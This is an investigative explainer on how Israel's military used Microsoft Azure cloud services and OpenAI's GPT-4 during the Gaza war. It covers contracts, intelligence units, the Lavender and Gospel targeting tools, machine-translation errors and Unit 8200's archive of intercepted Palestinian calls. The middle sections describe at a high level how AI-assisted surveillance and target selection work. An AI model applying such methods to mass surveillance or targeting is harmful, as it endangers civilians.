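# Microsoft and OpenAI technology in Israeli military operations in Gaza

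## How the Israeli military bought Microsoft and OpenAI services

During the war in Gaza that began in October 2023, the Israeli military rented data storage, computing power and artificial intelligence (AI) tools from Microsoft. It also used Microsoft to access GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. Most public information about these purchases comes from press investigations in 2025. The Guardian described an archive of intercepted Palestinian phone calls on Microsoft's servers. Afterward, in September 2025, Microsoft's president told staff that the company had "ceased and disabled" some services to one unit, according to extracts published by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre.

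Azure is Microsoft's cloud platform, a network of data centres whose capacity the company rents out. Customers pay for the storage and processing they use instead of buying servers, and can take more when they need it. Grim and Ahmed (2025) explain in *The Israeli military is one of Microsoft's top AI customers* that storage and computing have historically been Azure's most important parts, and Microsoft added OpenAI's language models after investing billions of dollars in that company. Azure customers can also buy ready-made AI services, such as translation and speech-to-text conversion.

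The Israel Ministry of Defense (IMOD) signs the main contracts and is Microsoft's formal client. The Israel Defense Forces (IDF), the country's military, use the services. The IDF's Unit 8200 intercepts communications, breaks codes and carries out surveillance, much as the National Security Agency does for the United States.

On 7 October 2023, militants led by Hamas, the Palestinian group that ruled Gaza, attacked Israel, killed about 1,200 people and took more than 250 hostages. Israel responded with a bombing campaign and, from late October, a ground invasion, with the declared goal of eradicating Hamas. It also fought Hezbollah, an ally of Hamas, in Lebanon. By February 2025, more than 50,000 people had died in Gaza and Lebanon combined, according to health ministry figures cited in the Associated Press (AP) report *Israel's use of Microsoft and OpenAI raises questions* (Mednick, Burke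 and Biesecker, 2025).

The commercial details come from two bodies of evidence. The first is a set of IMOD's commercial records and files from Microsoft's Israeli subsidiary. Drop Site News, an American outlet, obtained them and shared them with +972 Magazine, Local Call and the Guardian, and all four published in January 2025. Because their stories rest largely on the same leak, their agreement on a figure does not independently confirm it, although the reporters also interviewed Israeli defence and intelligence sources. The second is the internal company data and documents that the AP reviewed for its own investigation a month later. Microsoft declined to comment on the findings at the time.

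### The contract that outlasted a lost tender

In 2021 the Israeli government sought bids for Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion plan to move the computer systems of ministries and security bodies onto commercial clouds. Microsoft lost to Google and Amazon, which threatened its position as the military's top cloud supplier. But Israeli defence officials indicated to the company that the partnership would continue, according to Davies and Abraham (2025) in *Revealed*, the Guardian's account of the leak. Executives were hopeful because the military already used Microsoft's products extensively in its most secretive work. *Leaked documents expose deep ties between Israeli army and Microsoft* (+972 Magazine, January 2025) quotes a reference in the files to "sensitive workloads" that no other cloud company handled.

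The main contract that has come to light dates from 2021. It ran for three years and was worth $133 million, according to a document that AP reporters reviewed and described in the Irish Examiner's *US-made AI empowers Israel's warfare*. It made IMOD Microsoft's second-largest military customer in the world, after the United States. The contract averages about $44 million a year, but this is a poor guide to what Israel spent on the war, because the two sides agreed it at least 21 months before the war began and a three-year term from 2021 would have ended in 2024. Grim and Ahmed could not work out the full value of the ministry's dealings with Microsoft from the leaked files.

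Grim and Ahmed describe IMOD as an umbrella customer that oversaw the relationship, while individual units could sign contracts out of their own budgets. This helps explain why the AP found at least 635 separate subscriptions, which Microsoft filed under particular divisions, units, bases or project code words. A subscription is an account under which a customer uses and pays for Azure services, so the number gives some idea of how widely the platform had spread through the military, but little about what any one account was for. Some of the Microsoft products the military used were ordinary office tools, such as email and file management.

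Microsoft classed the Israeli military as an "S500" customer, a label for its highest-priority clients. The Irish Examiner reports that at least nine Microsoft employees in Israel worked on the account. One was a senior executive who had served 14 years in Unit 8200, and another had been an IT leader in military intelligence.

### The units and the engineers

Dozens of units in the air, ground and naval forces and in intelligence bought Azure services. The table lists some of the units that +972 Magazine, Davies and Abraham, and Grim and Ahmed identify as users of Microsoft products or support.

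| Unit | Work |
|---|---|
| Unit 8200 | Signals intelligence and surveillance |
| Unit 81 | Builds surveillance technology for the intelligence services |
| Unit 9900 | Collects and analyses visual intelligence |
| Ofek (air force) | Manages databases of potential airstrike targets |
| Matspen | Develops operational and combat support systems |
| Sapir | Maintains the computer infrastructure of military intelligence |
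| Mamram | Runs central computing for the whole military |
| Matzov | Encryption and information security |
| Military Advocate General's Corps | Prosecutes Palestinians, and soldiers who break the law, in the occupied territories |

Ofek has drawn the most attention because its databases form what the military calls its "target bank". +972 Magazine lists Ofek among the units using services that Azure provides, while Davies and Abraham, drawing on the same joint investigation, write that Ofek used Microsoft's communications and messaging software during the offensive. Both accounts identify Ofek as a Microsoft customer, but neither establishes that Azure hosted the target lists, which would be a much larger role than supplying messaging software.

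Israeli security forces use a system called Rolling Stone to manage the population registry and the movement of Palestinians in the West Bank and Gaza. Both outlets report that it ran with the help of Microsoft's technology, and +972 Magazine specifies that the technology was Azure.

Between October 2023 and the end of June 2024, the ministry also agreed to buy 19,000 hours of engineering support and consultancy for about $10 million, or a little over $500 an hour. That is roughly the time a dozen engineers would work full time over nine months. Grim and Ahmed report that the two sides were considering a further $30 million of support projects in 2024.

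Davies and Abraham report that Microsoft engineers helped two intelligence units, Unit 8200 and Unit 9900, use cloud infrastructure during the offensive, and that the company's staff and contractors advised the military both remotely and on its bases. Dozens of units bought "extended engineering services", a package in which Microsoft's experts join the customer's own team. An intelligence officer who had worked with Azure staff before the war told +972 Magazine that the developers were so embedded that he thought of them almost as members of the unit. He recalled that they had come to an army base to discuss building a system for monitoring Palestinians on Azure, because the system used so much data. This is one anonymous account, but it is consistent with the commercial records, which include workshops and private development meetings for military intelligence costing millions of dollars.

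### Why the military needed more capacity

The military's own servers were overwhelmed when the ground invasion began in late October 2023, according to Colonel Racheli Dembinsky, who commanded Mamram, the central computing unit that ran them. She told a conference near Tel Aviv in July 2024 that "resources were exhausted" and that the military then decided to "go outside, to the civilian world", where it could buy computing power and AI tools "without a glass ceiling", +972 Magazine reported.

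Besides spare capacity, the commercial clouds offered what Dembinsky called a "crazy wealth of services, big data, and AI". Dembinsky credited them with "very significant operational effectiveness" in Gaza. Army sources told +972 Magazine that rented storage also let soldiers draw on far more intelligence material, and keep it for longer, than the military's internal servers allowed. The military would still need somewhere to keep this growing store of data when the fighting slowed, though its shortage of processing power might ease.

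Dembinsky didn't name her suppliers, and the logos of Microsoft Azure, Google Cloud and Amazon Web Services appeared on the screen behind her, so her praise can't be attributed to Microsoft alone. Davies and Abraham report more direct evidence from the leaked files, which show that IMOD turned to Microsoft for rapid support to Mamram in November 2023, weeks after the shortage she described. The military's use of Azure storage and AI services rose steeply over the following months.

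The invasion sped up a turn to commercial suppliers that senior officers had already planned for. In a 2021 book, the then head of Unit 8200 predicted that the military's need for cloud computing would lead it into partnerships with companies such as Microsoft and Amazon. He compared these partnerships to the military's existing relationships with arms makers such as Lockheed Martin.

Accounts differ on how much secret material the military moved to civilian providers. An IDF spokesperson told +972 Magazine and Local Call in August 2024 that classified information stayed on the military's own segregated networks. But the two outlets had found that the army kept some intelligence from its mass surveillance of Gaza on Amazon's servers.

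### How OpenAI's models reached the military

The military began buying access to GPT-4 in August 2023, two months before the war, according to +972 Magazine. It bought the access from Microsoft, through Azure, and did not need to deal with OpenAI. In such sales, OpenAI supplies the model, Microsoft hosts it in its data centres, and the customer pays Microsoft. The customer's software sends text to the model and receives an answer. Microsoft was OpenAI's largest investor at the time of the reports, with a reported stake of about $13 billion.

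When reporters asked OpenAI about this in January 2025, a spokesperson replied, "OpenAI does not have a partnership with the IDF." This denies a direct relationship, but it is compatible with the military using OpenAI's models through Azure, and the leaked files show such sales. It also doesn't address whether OpenAI earned money from that use. OpenAI did not answer questions about whether it knew of the use, and referred Davies and Abraham to its usage policy, which prohibited customers from using its products to "develop or use weapons, injure others or destroy property".

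Until January 2024, that policy prohibited the use of OpenAI's services for "military and warfare". OpenAI then removed those words in a general rewrite. It kept the bans on weapons and on harming people, but allowed what it called "national security use cases that align with our mission", a phrase Mednick and colleagues quote. OpenAI's changelog dates the rewrite to 10 January 2024 and describes it only as making the policy clearer and adding guidance for specific services.

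For about five months, including the first three of the war, the Israeli military was buying GPT-4 while OpenAI's published rules excluded military use. It is unclear from the press reports whether those rules bound a customer whose contract was with Microsoft. Davies and Abraham note that the military's use of OpenAI's models on Azure began to spike around the time OpenAI rewrote the rules. The timing alone is weak evidence that one caused the other, because the war was increasing the military's demand for nearly everything it bought from Microsoft.

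OpenAI has since written much more detailed rules. Its current *Usage policies* (2026), which took effect on 20 November 2026, bar the use of its services to develop, procure or use weapons. National security and intelligence uses require OpenAI's review and approval, and customers may not automate high-stakes decisions in these areas without human review. Companies that run platforms giving others direct access to OpenAI's models must also get its approval, which is relevant to the kind of route the Israeli military used. The policy does not mention Azure, and it allows for separate agreements with particular partners.

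The policy refers to principles for national security work that OpenAI published in July 2026. The principles do not rule out intelligence or offensive military operations. Uses related to targeting are "not categorically disallowed", but they require closer scrutiny, and people must keep appropriate judgement over the use of force. OpenAI also pledges not to support war crimes or other gross violations of humanitarian law.

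The principles exclude only *domestic* mass surveillance, by which OpenAI means a government's mass surveillance of its own population or of other people within its jurisdiction. They do not mention Israel or address the contested legal question of whether Palestinians in Gaza and the West Bank are within Israel's jurisdiction. OpenAI's accompanying announcement, *Our approach to government and national security partnerships* (2026), names Australia, Canada, Japan, South Korea, Britain and several European countries as partners in cyber defence, but not Israel. That list does not cover access to the models through another company's cloud.

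## What the AI services did in intelligence and targeting work

The leaked sales records list the AI services that the military bought, but not how soldiers used them. The fullest account of their use is an Associated Press investigation from February 2025. The AP reviewed internal company data and documents, and interviewed six current and former members of the Israeli army, including three reserve intelligence officers. It also interviewed 14 current and former employees of Microsoft, OpenAI, Google and Amazon. Most of these people spoke anonymously.

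The investigation's growth figures come from the company data. Its description of how intelligence staff used Azure is less well supported because it depends largely on one officer who works with the systems. The military declined to answer detailed questions about its use of commercial AI products.

### How far the use of AI grew

The AP and +972 Magazine both found a steep rise, but they measured it from different starting points.

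| What grew | Increase | Compared with | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use of AI services, October 2023 | 7 times | The month before the war | +972 Magazine |
| Use of AI services, March 2024 | 64 times | The month before the war | +972 Magazine |
| Use of AI services, March 2024 | Nearly 200 times | Before the week leading up to the attack | Associated Press |
| Use of GPT-4 since October 2023 | 20 times | The pre-war period | +972 Magazine |
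| Monthly use of storage, first six months of the war | 60% higher | The four months before the war | +972 Magazine |
| Data stored, July 2024 | Doubled, to more than 13.6 petabytes | Before the attack | Associated Press |
| Use of servers, first two months of the war | Up by almost two-thirds | The start of the war | Associated Press |

For March 2024, the AP's multiple is about three times as large as +972 Magazine's, but both could be correct. If the outlets measured the same thing, the gap could be explained by the AP using a starting level about a third of +972 Magazine's, and use of newly bought services can easily vary that much from week to week. The outlets may also have used different measures, such as spending in one case and volume of use in the other.

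A large multiple can also come from a small starting point. A customer whose monthly spending rose from $500 to $100,000 would show a 200-fold increase, while one whose spending rose from $1 million to $3 million would show a threefold increase but add about 20 times as much money. The military began buying GPT-4 only in August 2023, so the pre-war baseline for that model covers two months at most. Neither outlet reported how many words the military translated or how much it spent on AI each month.

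The AP reported that the data the military stored on Microsoft's servers doubled to 13.6 petabytes, which means the military had roughly 6.8 petabytes there before the war and added as much again in about nine months. The AP calculated that the total was about 350 times the digital memory needed to store every book in the Library of Congress. The total covers everything the military stored with Microsoft, and the share that was intelligence material is unknown.

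Translation made up about half of the Israeli military's average monthly use of AI services in the first year of the war, and GPT-4 about a quarter, according to documents +972 Magazine saw. The military also bought tools for speech-to-text and automatic document analysis. Microsoft later confirmed supplying Azure AI services, including translation, but reported no evidence that anyone had used its technology to target or harm people in Gaza (Biesecker, Burke and Mednick, 2025, *Microsoft says it provided AI to Israeli military for war*).

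About a third of the purchases were for air-gapped systems, which are not connected to the internet or other public networks. +972 Magazine took this as a sign that the military used the tools for combat or intelligence rather than for logistics and paperwork. The documents do not show whether GPT-4 ran on such systems, but two sources in Unit 8200 confirmed that military intelligence had bought Azure storage and AI services to gather intelligence.

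The AP found that about two weeks after the October attack, someone at Unit 8200's base asked Microsoft to postpone planned maintenance for the rest of the year because an interruption could have "a direct impact on life-saving systems". It was one of about 130 direct requests from the military that Microsoft's support team handled in the first ten months of the war.

### From an intercepted call to a strike

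The sequence below combines what the intelligence officer told the AP with the military's description of its own procedures. Neither the AP nor +972 Magazine traced an individual intercepted call through every step.

1. The military intercepts phone calls, texts and audio messages with its own surveillance technology, and compiles them on Azure.
2. AI services on Azure transcribe the recordings and translate the text.
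3. Officers use Azure to search the text for terms and patterns. They can find a conversation between two people in a 50-page document, or passages in which people give each other directions.
4. Officers compare the results with the military's in-house targeting systems. Directions in a conversation, for example, can help those systems pinpoint a location. The comparison also runs the other way, from the in-house systems to the material on Azure.
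5. The military's own software, such as Lavender or Gospel, suggests a person or a building as a possible target.
6. An intelligence analyst examines the suggestion, an intelligence officer approves the target, and a commander decides whether to attack.
7. The military carries out the strike.

The leaked documents do not show how units used GPT-4. It can translate, summarise or search text, so it could have helped with any of the work on Azure. The company data that the AP reviewed shows heavy use of OpenAI models, but not which ones.

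An intelligence officer who used Lavender told the AP that it ranks people from 0 to 100 by how likely they are to be militants, using intelligence such as family ties and intercepted calls. A December 2024 Washington Post investigation, reprinted by the NZ Herald, lists other things that could raise a score, including belonging to a WhatsApp group with a known militant and frequently changing address or phone number.

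Human Rights Watch (2024) believes that Unit 8200's head of AI was talking about Lavender, or a tool built on the same technology, in a February 2023 presentation. He described a method called positive-unlabelled learning, which starts with a group of people the military already suspects and a much larger population it has not judged. The software looks for characteristics that the suspects share, then searches the larger population for people who resemble them. Officers set the score above which someone can become a target. The method does not need a confirmed list of civilians, so its mistakes are hard to count. Even a low error rate can affect many people. Wrongly flagging 1% of a million adults, for example, would affect 10,000 people.

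In *The IDF's Use of Data Technologies in Intelligence Processing*, a page last updated in October 2026, the IDF (2024) describes Lavender much more modestly, calling it a general-purpose database that connects existing intelligence about members of armed groups in Gaza. The IDF does not mention scores on the page, and it denies that Lavender is a list of people the military may attack.

Gospel, or Habsora in Hebrew, combines data from many sources and directs analysts to buildings and other physical objects that may have links to an armed group. According to the NZ Herald reprint, Aviv Kohavi, a former chief of staff, boasted in 2023 that analysts used to produce 50 targets a year in Gaza and that the machine produced 100 a day.

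Unit 8200's leaders debated hiring a contractor such as Palantir, an American data-mining company, before choosing to build their own software. Azure's language tools let analysts process more speech and text, which they could then compare with the output of Lavender and Gospel. As far as the reporting shows, Azure's tools did not replace the unit's own software.

### Where errors can enter

The most specific testimony about the services' weaknesses concerns translation. One intelligence officer told the AP that he had seen targeting mistakes based on incorrect machine translations from Arabic to Hebrew. In one case, the software confused two meanings of an Arabic word that can refer to a payment or to the grip on the launch tube of a rocket-propelled grenade. The person checking the translation missed the error at first, and it could have put people talking about payments on target lists.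 The officer happened to be there and caught it.

Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, told Democracy Now! in August 2026 that the mistranslation in this near miss had "added people to a targeting list", but the AP's original report doesn't support that. The report also doesn't name the translation software, so the error can't be attributed to Azure. An internal audit found similar problems in the military's own tools, some of which failed to recognize key Arabic slang, according to the NZ Herald reprint. Hamas members often used the word for watermelon as code for a bomb, and the software could not distinguish these conversations from talk about fruit.

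Transcription errors can be harder to spot because the reader sees only fluent text. An officer who doubts a transcript can check it by listening to the original call. OpenAI has acknowledged that Whisper, its speech recognition model, sometimes invents passages that nobody spoke, including violent rhetoric. The AP raises this as a risk but does not show that the military used Whisper.

Documents can also lead to mistakes. The same intelligence officer described a spreadsheet titled "finals" in Arabic that was the only incriminating evidence attached to several people's profiles. It was an exam list with the names of at least 1,000 high school students in one part of Gaza, whom the system had misidentified as potential militants. The officer caught this error too. The AP does not specify whether the system was Azure's document tool or the military's own software.

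A sceptical reviewer with enough time should be able to correct all of these mistakes. Tal Mimran, who served for ten years as a reserve legal officer in the Israeli military, doubts that reviewers always have the time or the scepticism. He told the AP that up to 20 people used to need a day or more to review and approve a single airstrike, and that the military was now approving hundreds a week. He warned of confirmation bias, the tendency to accept whatever fits an existing belief. Some reviewers might be lazy, he said, while others might be afraid to contradict the machine and turn out to be wrong. The officer who found the exam list also worried about colleagues younger than 20, who were under pressure to find targets quickly.

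### The military's defence

The military told the AP that AI tools "make more targets faster, but not at the expense of accuracy" and had often helped minimise civilian casualties. It said an Arabic-speaking officer has to review any translated phone conversation used to identify a target. In its published account, the military says Lavender and Gospel can never be the sole basis for a target. It says analysts must examine the underlying sources independently, and commanders must weigh the expected harm to civilians separately for each strike.

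*The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, sets out a reasonable case for such tools: software can sift far more intelligence than human analysts can, and this should reduce unintended casualties if more intelligence leads to more accurate decisions. The military has not published error rates that would let outsiders check whether decisions became more accurate. The number of mistakes also depends on the number of strikes. If AI halved the share of mistaken strikes while the number of strikes rose tenfold, there would be five times as many mistakes.

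The main dispute is about whether soldiers followed the rules. Before the war, analysts needed two pieces of human-derived intelligence to confirm a Lavender prediction. The military reduced this to one when the war began, two people told the Washington Post. According to the NZ Herald reprint, a soldier said some poorly trained troops attacked people without corroborating the predictions at all. Reviews of suggested targets took from three minutes to five hours. Unit 8200 had also cut Arabic specialists as it reorganised around engineering before the war, which would make it harder to find staff to check translations carefully.

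In an earlier investigation by Yuval Abraham, excerpted by Longreads (2024), one source said that he and his colleagues often spent about 20 seconds on each person Lavender had marked, mainly to confirm that the target was male, although they knew the system was wrong in about 10% of cases. Abraham has since co-directed *NAZA*, a 2026 documentary on Israeli military systems that features interviews with 24 soldiers. Manning reports in *A genocide from the inside* (2026) that Israel responded with a 10-page document. Abraham also co-wrote the Guardian's account of the leaked Microsoft files, so his film and articles are not independent of each other. The Washington Post's reporting is better corroboration because its reporters interviewed more than a dozen people themselves.

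Critics conclude that human approval offers little protection at this speed. Ben Daniel (2026) argues in *Israel's leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible* that when officers approve targets in seconds, a signature reveals "remarkably little" about who is dying and why. The military's written procedures don't answer this objection, because they describe what reviewers must do, not how long they spent doing it. However, the soldiers' accounts mostly concern the early part of the war and don't establish how common the shortcuts were.

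### The strike on the Hijazi family

One airstrike in Lebanon shows how hard it is to trace a death back to an AI system. On 5 November 2023, an Israeli airstrike hit the car Hoda Hijazi was driving as she fled the fighting near the border with her mother and her three daughters, aged 10, 12 and 14. Her mother and daughters died, and Hijazi survived with injuries.

That evening the military told the Times of Israel that it had struck "a suspicious vehicle containing several terrorists" and was examining the claim that civilians had been inside. Human Rights Watch (2023) reviewed footage from a shop about 1.7 kilometres away, where the family had stopped shortly before the strike. The footage shows women and children with the car. The organisation found no evidence of a military target nearby. The day after the strike, the military released a video of it among similar material and said its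 jets had hit just over 450 Hamas targets. The AP identified the location by matching the road and terrain to satellite images.

An Israeli intelligence officer told the AP that AI had helped pinpoint every target in the previous three years. In this case, he said, it had probably pinpointed a residence, and other intelligence could have placed a person there. At some point the car left the residence, and people in the target room would have decided to strike it. The error could have happened at any stage. Old information might have led to the wrong house, or the military might have hit the wrong vehicle. A second source with knowledge of the strike confirmed in a message that it was a mistake, but gave no details.

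The officer was reconstructing what had likely happened, and the AP does not report that he had worked on this strike. A military spokesperson denied that AI systems were used "during the airstrike itself" but refused to say whether software had helped to choose the target beforehand or whether the choice was wrong. The military said that officials had examined the incident and expressed sorrow for the outcome.

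Lavender is unlikely to have been responsible, because both the military and Human Rights Watch describe it as a tool for assessing people in Gaza. Even if another system flagged a house, the fatal mistake could have been a human one, such as misjudging who was in the car. The military's records might not show whether the mistake came from a person or an algorithm. Former senior officials told the Washington Post that intelligence reports to commanders did not distinguish between findings from algorithms and those from people, according to the NZ Herald reprint.

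The link to Microsoft is weaker still. To establish it, investigators would need evidence that the military chose the target with the help of text processed on Azure, and that an error in that text led the military to the car. The AP published no such evidence. The company data it reviewed measures how much the military used Microsoft's services, and investigators can't use it to connect those services to a particular strike.

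## The archive of intercepted Palestinian phone calls on Azure

On 6 August 2025, the Guardian, +972 Magazine and Local Call reported that Unit 8200 had been storing recordings of millions of Palestinian phone calls on Azure since 2022. The reporters used leaked Microsoft documents and interviewed 11 people from the company and Israeli military intelligence. The Guardian's *‘A million calls an hour’* and +972 Magazine's *Microsoft storing Israeli intelligence trove used to attack Palestinians* both present this joint investigation. The documents cover Microsoft's dealings with the unit and the amount of data the military stored. The reporters relied on anonymous sources for what intelligence officers did with the calls.

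### Sariel's turn to mass interception

Yossi Sariel, who commanded Unit 8200 from early 2021 until late 2024, drove the project. In 2015 he was an intelligence officer in the military's Central Command when Palestinians carried out a wave of stabbings and other attacks in the West Bank, Jerusalem and Israel. Many of the attackers were teenagers unknown to the security services. In his 2021 book, published under a pen name, Sariel wrote that some attackers had not known even a day earlier what they would do, which left traditional intelligence agencies "helpless". He also predicted that militaries would partner with cloud companies.

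These attackers had given the agency no reason to select them for surveillance. Sariel's solution was to start "tracking everyone, all the time", according to an officer who served under him. Over the next few years he led a project that intercepted and stored far more Palestinian communications, combined several intelligence databases and used AI to predict who might be dangerous. "Suddenly the entire public was our enemy," another source who worked on the project told the Guardian.

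In this period the unit developed a system called "noisy message", which scans all text messages between Palestinians in the West Bank. It rates the risk of each message by whether it contains words the unit considers suspicious, and it can identify messages about weapons or wanting to die. Sources said the unit was still using it in 2025. Neither outlet reports how often the ratings are wrong, but software that looks for particular words can easily flag a joke or a figure of speech.

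Phone calls were a harder problem than text messages because audio takes up much more space. At the rate implied by the Guardian's figures, an hour of audio needs about 57.5 million bytes, enough for roughly 410,000 standard text messages at their maximum size of 140 bytes. Unit 8200's leaders concluded that the military's servers had neither the storage nor the computing power for an entire population's calls, and Sariel turned to Microsoft.

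### Two accounts of the meeting with Satya Nadella

Sariel met Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, at the company's headquarters near Seattle in late 2021. Other Israeli intelligence officers and senior Microsoft executives attended. The unit told Microsoft that it wanted to move as much as 70% of its data to Azure over time, including secret and top secret material.

Internal Microsoft records seen by the Guardian show that Nadella supported this aim. He suggested that they start with certain workloads and "gradually move towards the 70% mark". He also called building the partnership "so critical" and said Microsoft was committed to providing resources. Sariel spoke of "sensitive workloads" and does not appear to have told Nadella that he planned to store Palestinians' phone calls. The documents summarising the meeting do not mention Palestinians, according to +972 Magazine.

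Microsoft disputes that Nadella personally supported the project. A spokesperson said he attended the last ten minutes of the meeting and there was "no discussion" of what the data contained. The company said the meeting was about cybersecurity and that the unit wanted to assess how well Azure protected data. It also denied that the two men were close, although a senior intelligence source recalled Sariel bragging about the connection. Microsoft said their only later contact was a condolence card Sariel sent after Nadella's son died.

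These accounts are more compatible than they first appear. If Nadella attended only the last ten minutes, he could have missed the description of sensitive intelligence material, which the records place earlier in the meeting, and still have endorsed the plan. If the records are accurate, he backed moving most of a spy agency's data to Azure, which seems to count as support. But they do not show that he knew about the phone calls.

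### The segregated area and what engineers knew

Early in 2022, engineers from Microsoft and Unit 8200 began building a customised area within Azure, separate from the rest of the platform. Microsoft's engineers added extra security on the unit's instructions, and the design let intelligence officers use the cloud from their own bases. One document describes the contact between the two sides as "daily, top down and bottom up". Some of the Microsoft employees had served in Unit 8200, which made the collaboration "much easier", according to an intelligence source.

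The Guardian reports that the work was done in considerable secrecy and that engineers were told not to mention Unit 8200 by name. Microsoft denied that the project was secret and said it offered specific protections to many customers, including retailers, financial companies and governments.

The documents suggest Microsoft engineers understood that the unit would store raw intelligence on Azure, including audio files. Some staff in Israel also appear to have known what the unit hoped to achieve. An intelligence source told +972 Magazine that executives at Microsoft's Israeli subsidiary were not supposed to learn exactly what the data was. The source said it was easy to work out, because the executives had heard that the unit had run out of server space and that the files were audio.

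That is a reasonable inference, but it is only one person's about what others knew. Someone can also know that a spy agency is storing audio without knowing that it records a whole population rather than a list of suspects.

Microsoft said it had "no information" about the kind of data the unit kept on Azure and had never been aware of its services being used to surveil civilians or collect their calls. This is hard to reconcile with documents suggesting that its engineers expected audio files. The company also said it "did not build or consult with Unit 8200" on a cloud-based surveillance system. That could be true in a narrow sense, because the reporting describes Microsoft's engineers working on secure storage, not on software for intercepting or searching calls.

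In documents from 2023, Microsoft estimated that its partnership with the unit would bring in hundreds of millions of dollars over five years, and its executives called the work "an incredibly powerful brand moment" for Azure. The unit's leaders hoped to expand the work tenfold.

Some members of the unit were less enthusiastic. A source familiar with the project said moving the data to Microsoft cost significantly more than buying servers and processors would have. Others felt uncomfortable about keeping sensitive information overseas. If the source was right about the cost, Sariel's enthusiasm for the cloud probably mattered as much as the shortage of space. A former colleague said Sariel had obtained "a huge budget" by presenting the partnership as the solution to the unit's problems with the Palestinians.

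### From chosen suspects to searching backwards

Before the move to Azure, Unit 8200's own servers could store the calls of tens of thousands of Palestinians whom it had defined as suspects. Azure let it store the calls of millions. Israel had long intercepted Palestinian calls because it controlled the telecommunications infrastructure, so the main change was the number of recordings the unit could keep.

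The extra storage is most useful when a person first attracts the unit's attention. Suppose an officer becomes interested in someone on 30 June. Under the old method, the unit would start recording the person's calls that day and would have no earlier ones. With the archive, the officer can play back calls from the beginning of June. The unit has to record everyone for this to work, because it can't know in advance whose calls it will want.

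Several intelligence sources said the unit usually kept calls for about a month and could keep them longer when it needed to. The archive included calls to Israeli and international numbers, so it contained the voices of people outside the occupied territories.

### How large the archive was

The leaked files suggest that by July 2025 Microsoft's servers in the Netherlands held 11,500 terabytes of Israeli military data. Smaller amounts were in Ireland and Israel. Some of this data may have belonged to units other than Unit 8200. In September 2025, the Guardian put the call archive itself at up to 8,000 terabytes, in an article excerpted in Law in Action's *Big Tech and Military*. The table separates published figures from calculations based on them.

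| Measure | Amount | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| Israeli military data in the Netherlands, July 2025 | 11,500 terabytes | Leaked files |
| The same data expressed as audio | About 200 million hours | The Guardian's equivalent |
| Space needed for an hour of audio | About 57.5 megabytes | Calculation: 11,500 terabytes ÷ 200 million hours |
| Call archive | Up to 8,000 terabytes | The Guardian, September 2025 |
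| Call archive expressed as audio | About 139 million hours | Calculation: 8,000 terabytes ÷ 57.5 megabytes |

The hour figures are converted from storage space, not counted from recordings. At 57.5 megabytes an hour, the audio would use about 128 kilobits a second, twice the standard rate for one direction of a digital landline call. Mobile networks compress speech much further, so the archive could have held far more than 139 million hours if the unit kept the calls compressed. It would have held fewer if other material took up some of the space.

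The calculated total of 139 million hours is surprisingly large for a month of calls. Over 30 days, it comes to about 4.6 million hours a day, or nearly an hour for each of the roughly five million Palestinians in Gaza and the West Bank, including small children. The unit may have kept many calls for longer than a month, or the 8,000 terabytes may have included backup copies or other kinds of data.

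Intelligence officers used the slogan "a million calls an hour" to convey the project's ambition, but nobody has published a measurement to support it. That rate would mean 24 million calls a day, or almost five for every resident. The Guardian's description of "millions" of calls each day is vaguer but more plausible.

### What officers used the calls for

Three Unit 8200 sources said the archive had helped the military prepare deadly airstrikes in Gaza. One said that officers planning to strike a person in a densely populated area used the system to examine calls made by people nearby. The Guardian does not specify whether this was to locate the target or to find out which civilians were at risk.

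Sources said officers used the archive more during the war, alongside the military's own targeting tools, including Lavender and Gospel. The destruction of Gaza's phone infrastructure reduced the number of calls, but the stored material remained useful. Interest in the system grew as officers came to expect long-term Israeli control of Gaza, as in the West Bank.

A senior Microsoft source said the company had told Israeli defence officials not to use its systems to identify targets for lethal strikes. If this source and the Unit 8200 sources are all correct, the military ignored that condition. But neither outlet links a recorded call to a particular strike.

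The system's initial focus was the West Bank, where about three million Palestinians live under military occupation. An intelligence officer who had recently served there said that when the military wanted to arrest someone but lacked a good enough reason, the archive was "where they find the excuse". The officer also said that almost nobody in the territories was "clean" any longer. This is plausible when everyone is recorded, because a month of private conversation is likely to contain something that an officer can present as incriminating. Sources also relayed claims from within the unit that the information had been used to blackmail people and to justify killings after the fact. These claims are less well supported, since the articles give no individual cases.

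Several sources insisted that the system had prevented attacks and saved Israeli lives. One officer told +972 Magazine that it was reassuring to know the system would pick up someone saying they wanted to become a martyr. But the quoted sources do not name any attack that the system stopped, and it had been operating for at least nine months when the Hamas-led attack of 7 October 2023 took place, which it did not prevent.

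The attack brought heavy criticism of the unit's reliance on technology. *Microsoft’s Crackdown on Unit 8200 Reveals Tech’s Intermediary Role* (Berger, 2025) cites Ran Heilbrunn's argument that the unit had treated speech-to-text programs and Google searches as substitutes for fluent Arabic. Sariel resigned in September 2024 and accepted responsibility for the unit's part in the failure.

The archive may have helped stop smaller attacks in the West Bank but given no warning of this one. The planners may have avoided phones, or officers may have failed to search for or understand the relevant calls. Berger worries that the failure will push the unit towards even more intrusive surveillance, because its officers will fear missing another attack.

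### The military's denial

Before publication, an IDF spokesperson said the military worked with civilian companies under "legally supervised agreements" and in accordance with international law. After publication, the spokesperson thanked Microsoft for its cybersecurity support and denied that the company was working, or had ever worked, with the military "on the storage or processing of data".

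Taken literally, the spokesperson's statement conflicts with what Microsoft has confirmed. The company acknowledged supplying AI services including translation, which is a form of data processing, and it later found evidence that supported parts of the Guardian's report. Even if the spokesperson meant that the military handled its own data and only rented the servers, the statement would not answer the reporters' main allegation, that Unit 8200 kept the calls on Microsoft's servers.

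### Why storage in Europe mattered

Israel's Justice and Finance ministries had worried that if intelligence was kept abroad, lawsuits could force foreign cloud companies to hand over data that Israel was suspected of using to violate human rights, +972 Magazine reports. In a 2022 internal opinion, the Justice Ministry noted that France and Germany required companies to check their supply chains for human rights violations, and that the Netherlands was working on a similar law. The ministry warned that such laws could lead to orders "to prevent or restrict services" to Israel if it emerged that the cloud companies were operating in the occupied territories. Unit 8200 continued its partnership with Microsoft despite these concerns.

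The complaints that followed the investigation relied on a different law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), in force across the European Union since 2018. It protects people regardless of nationality when a company processes their personal data through its European operations. The GDPR distinguishes between a controller, which decides why and how to use the data, and a processor, which handles the data on the controller's behalf. A company that rents out cloud storage is normally a processor, which has fewer duties than a controller but can still break the law.

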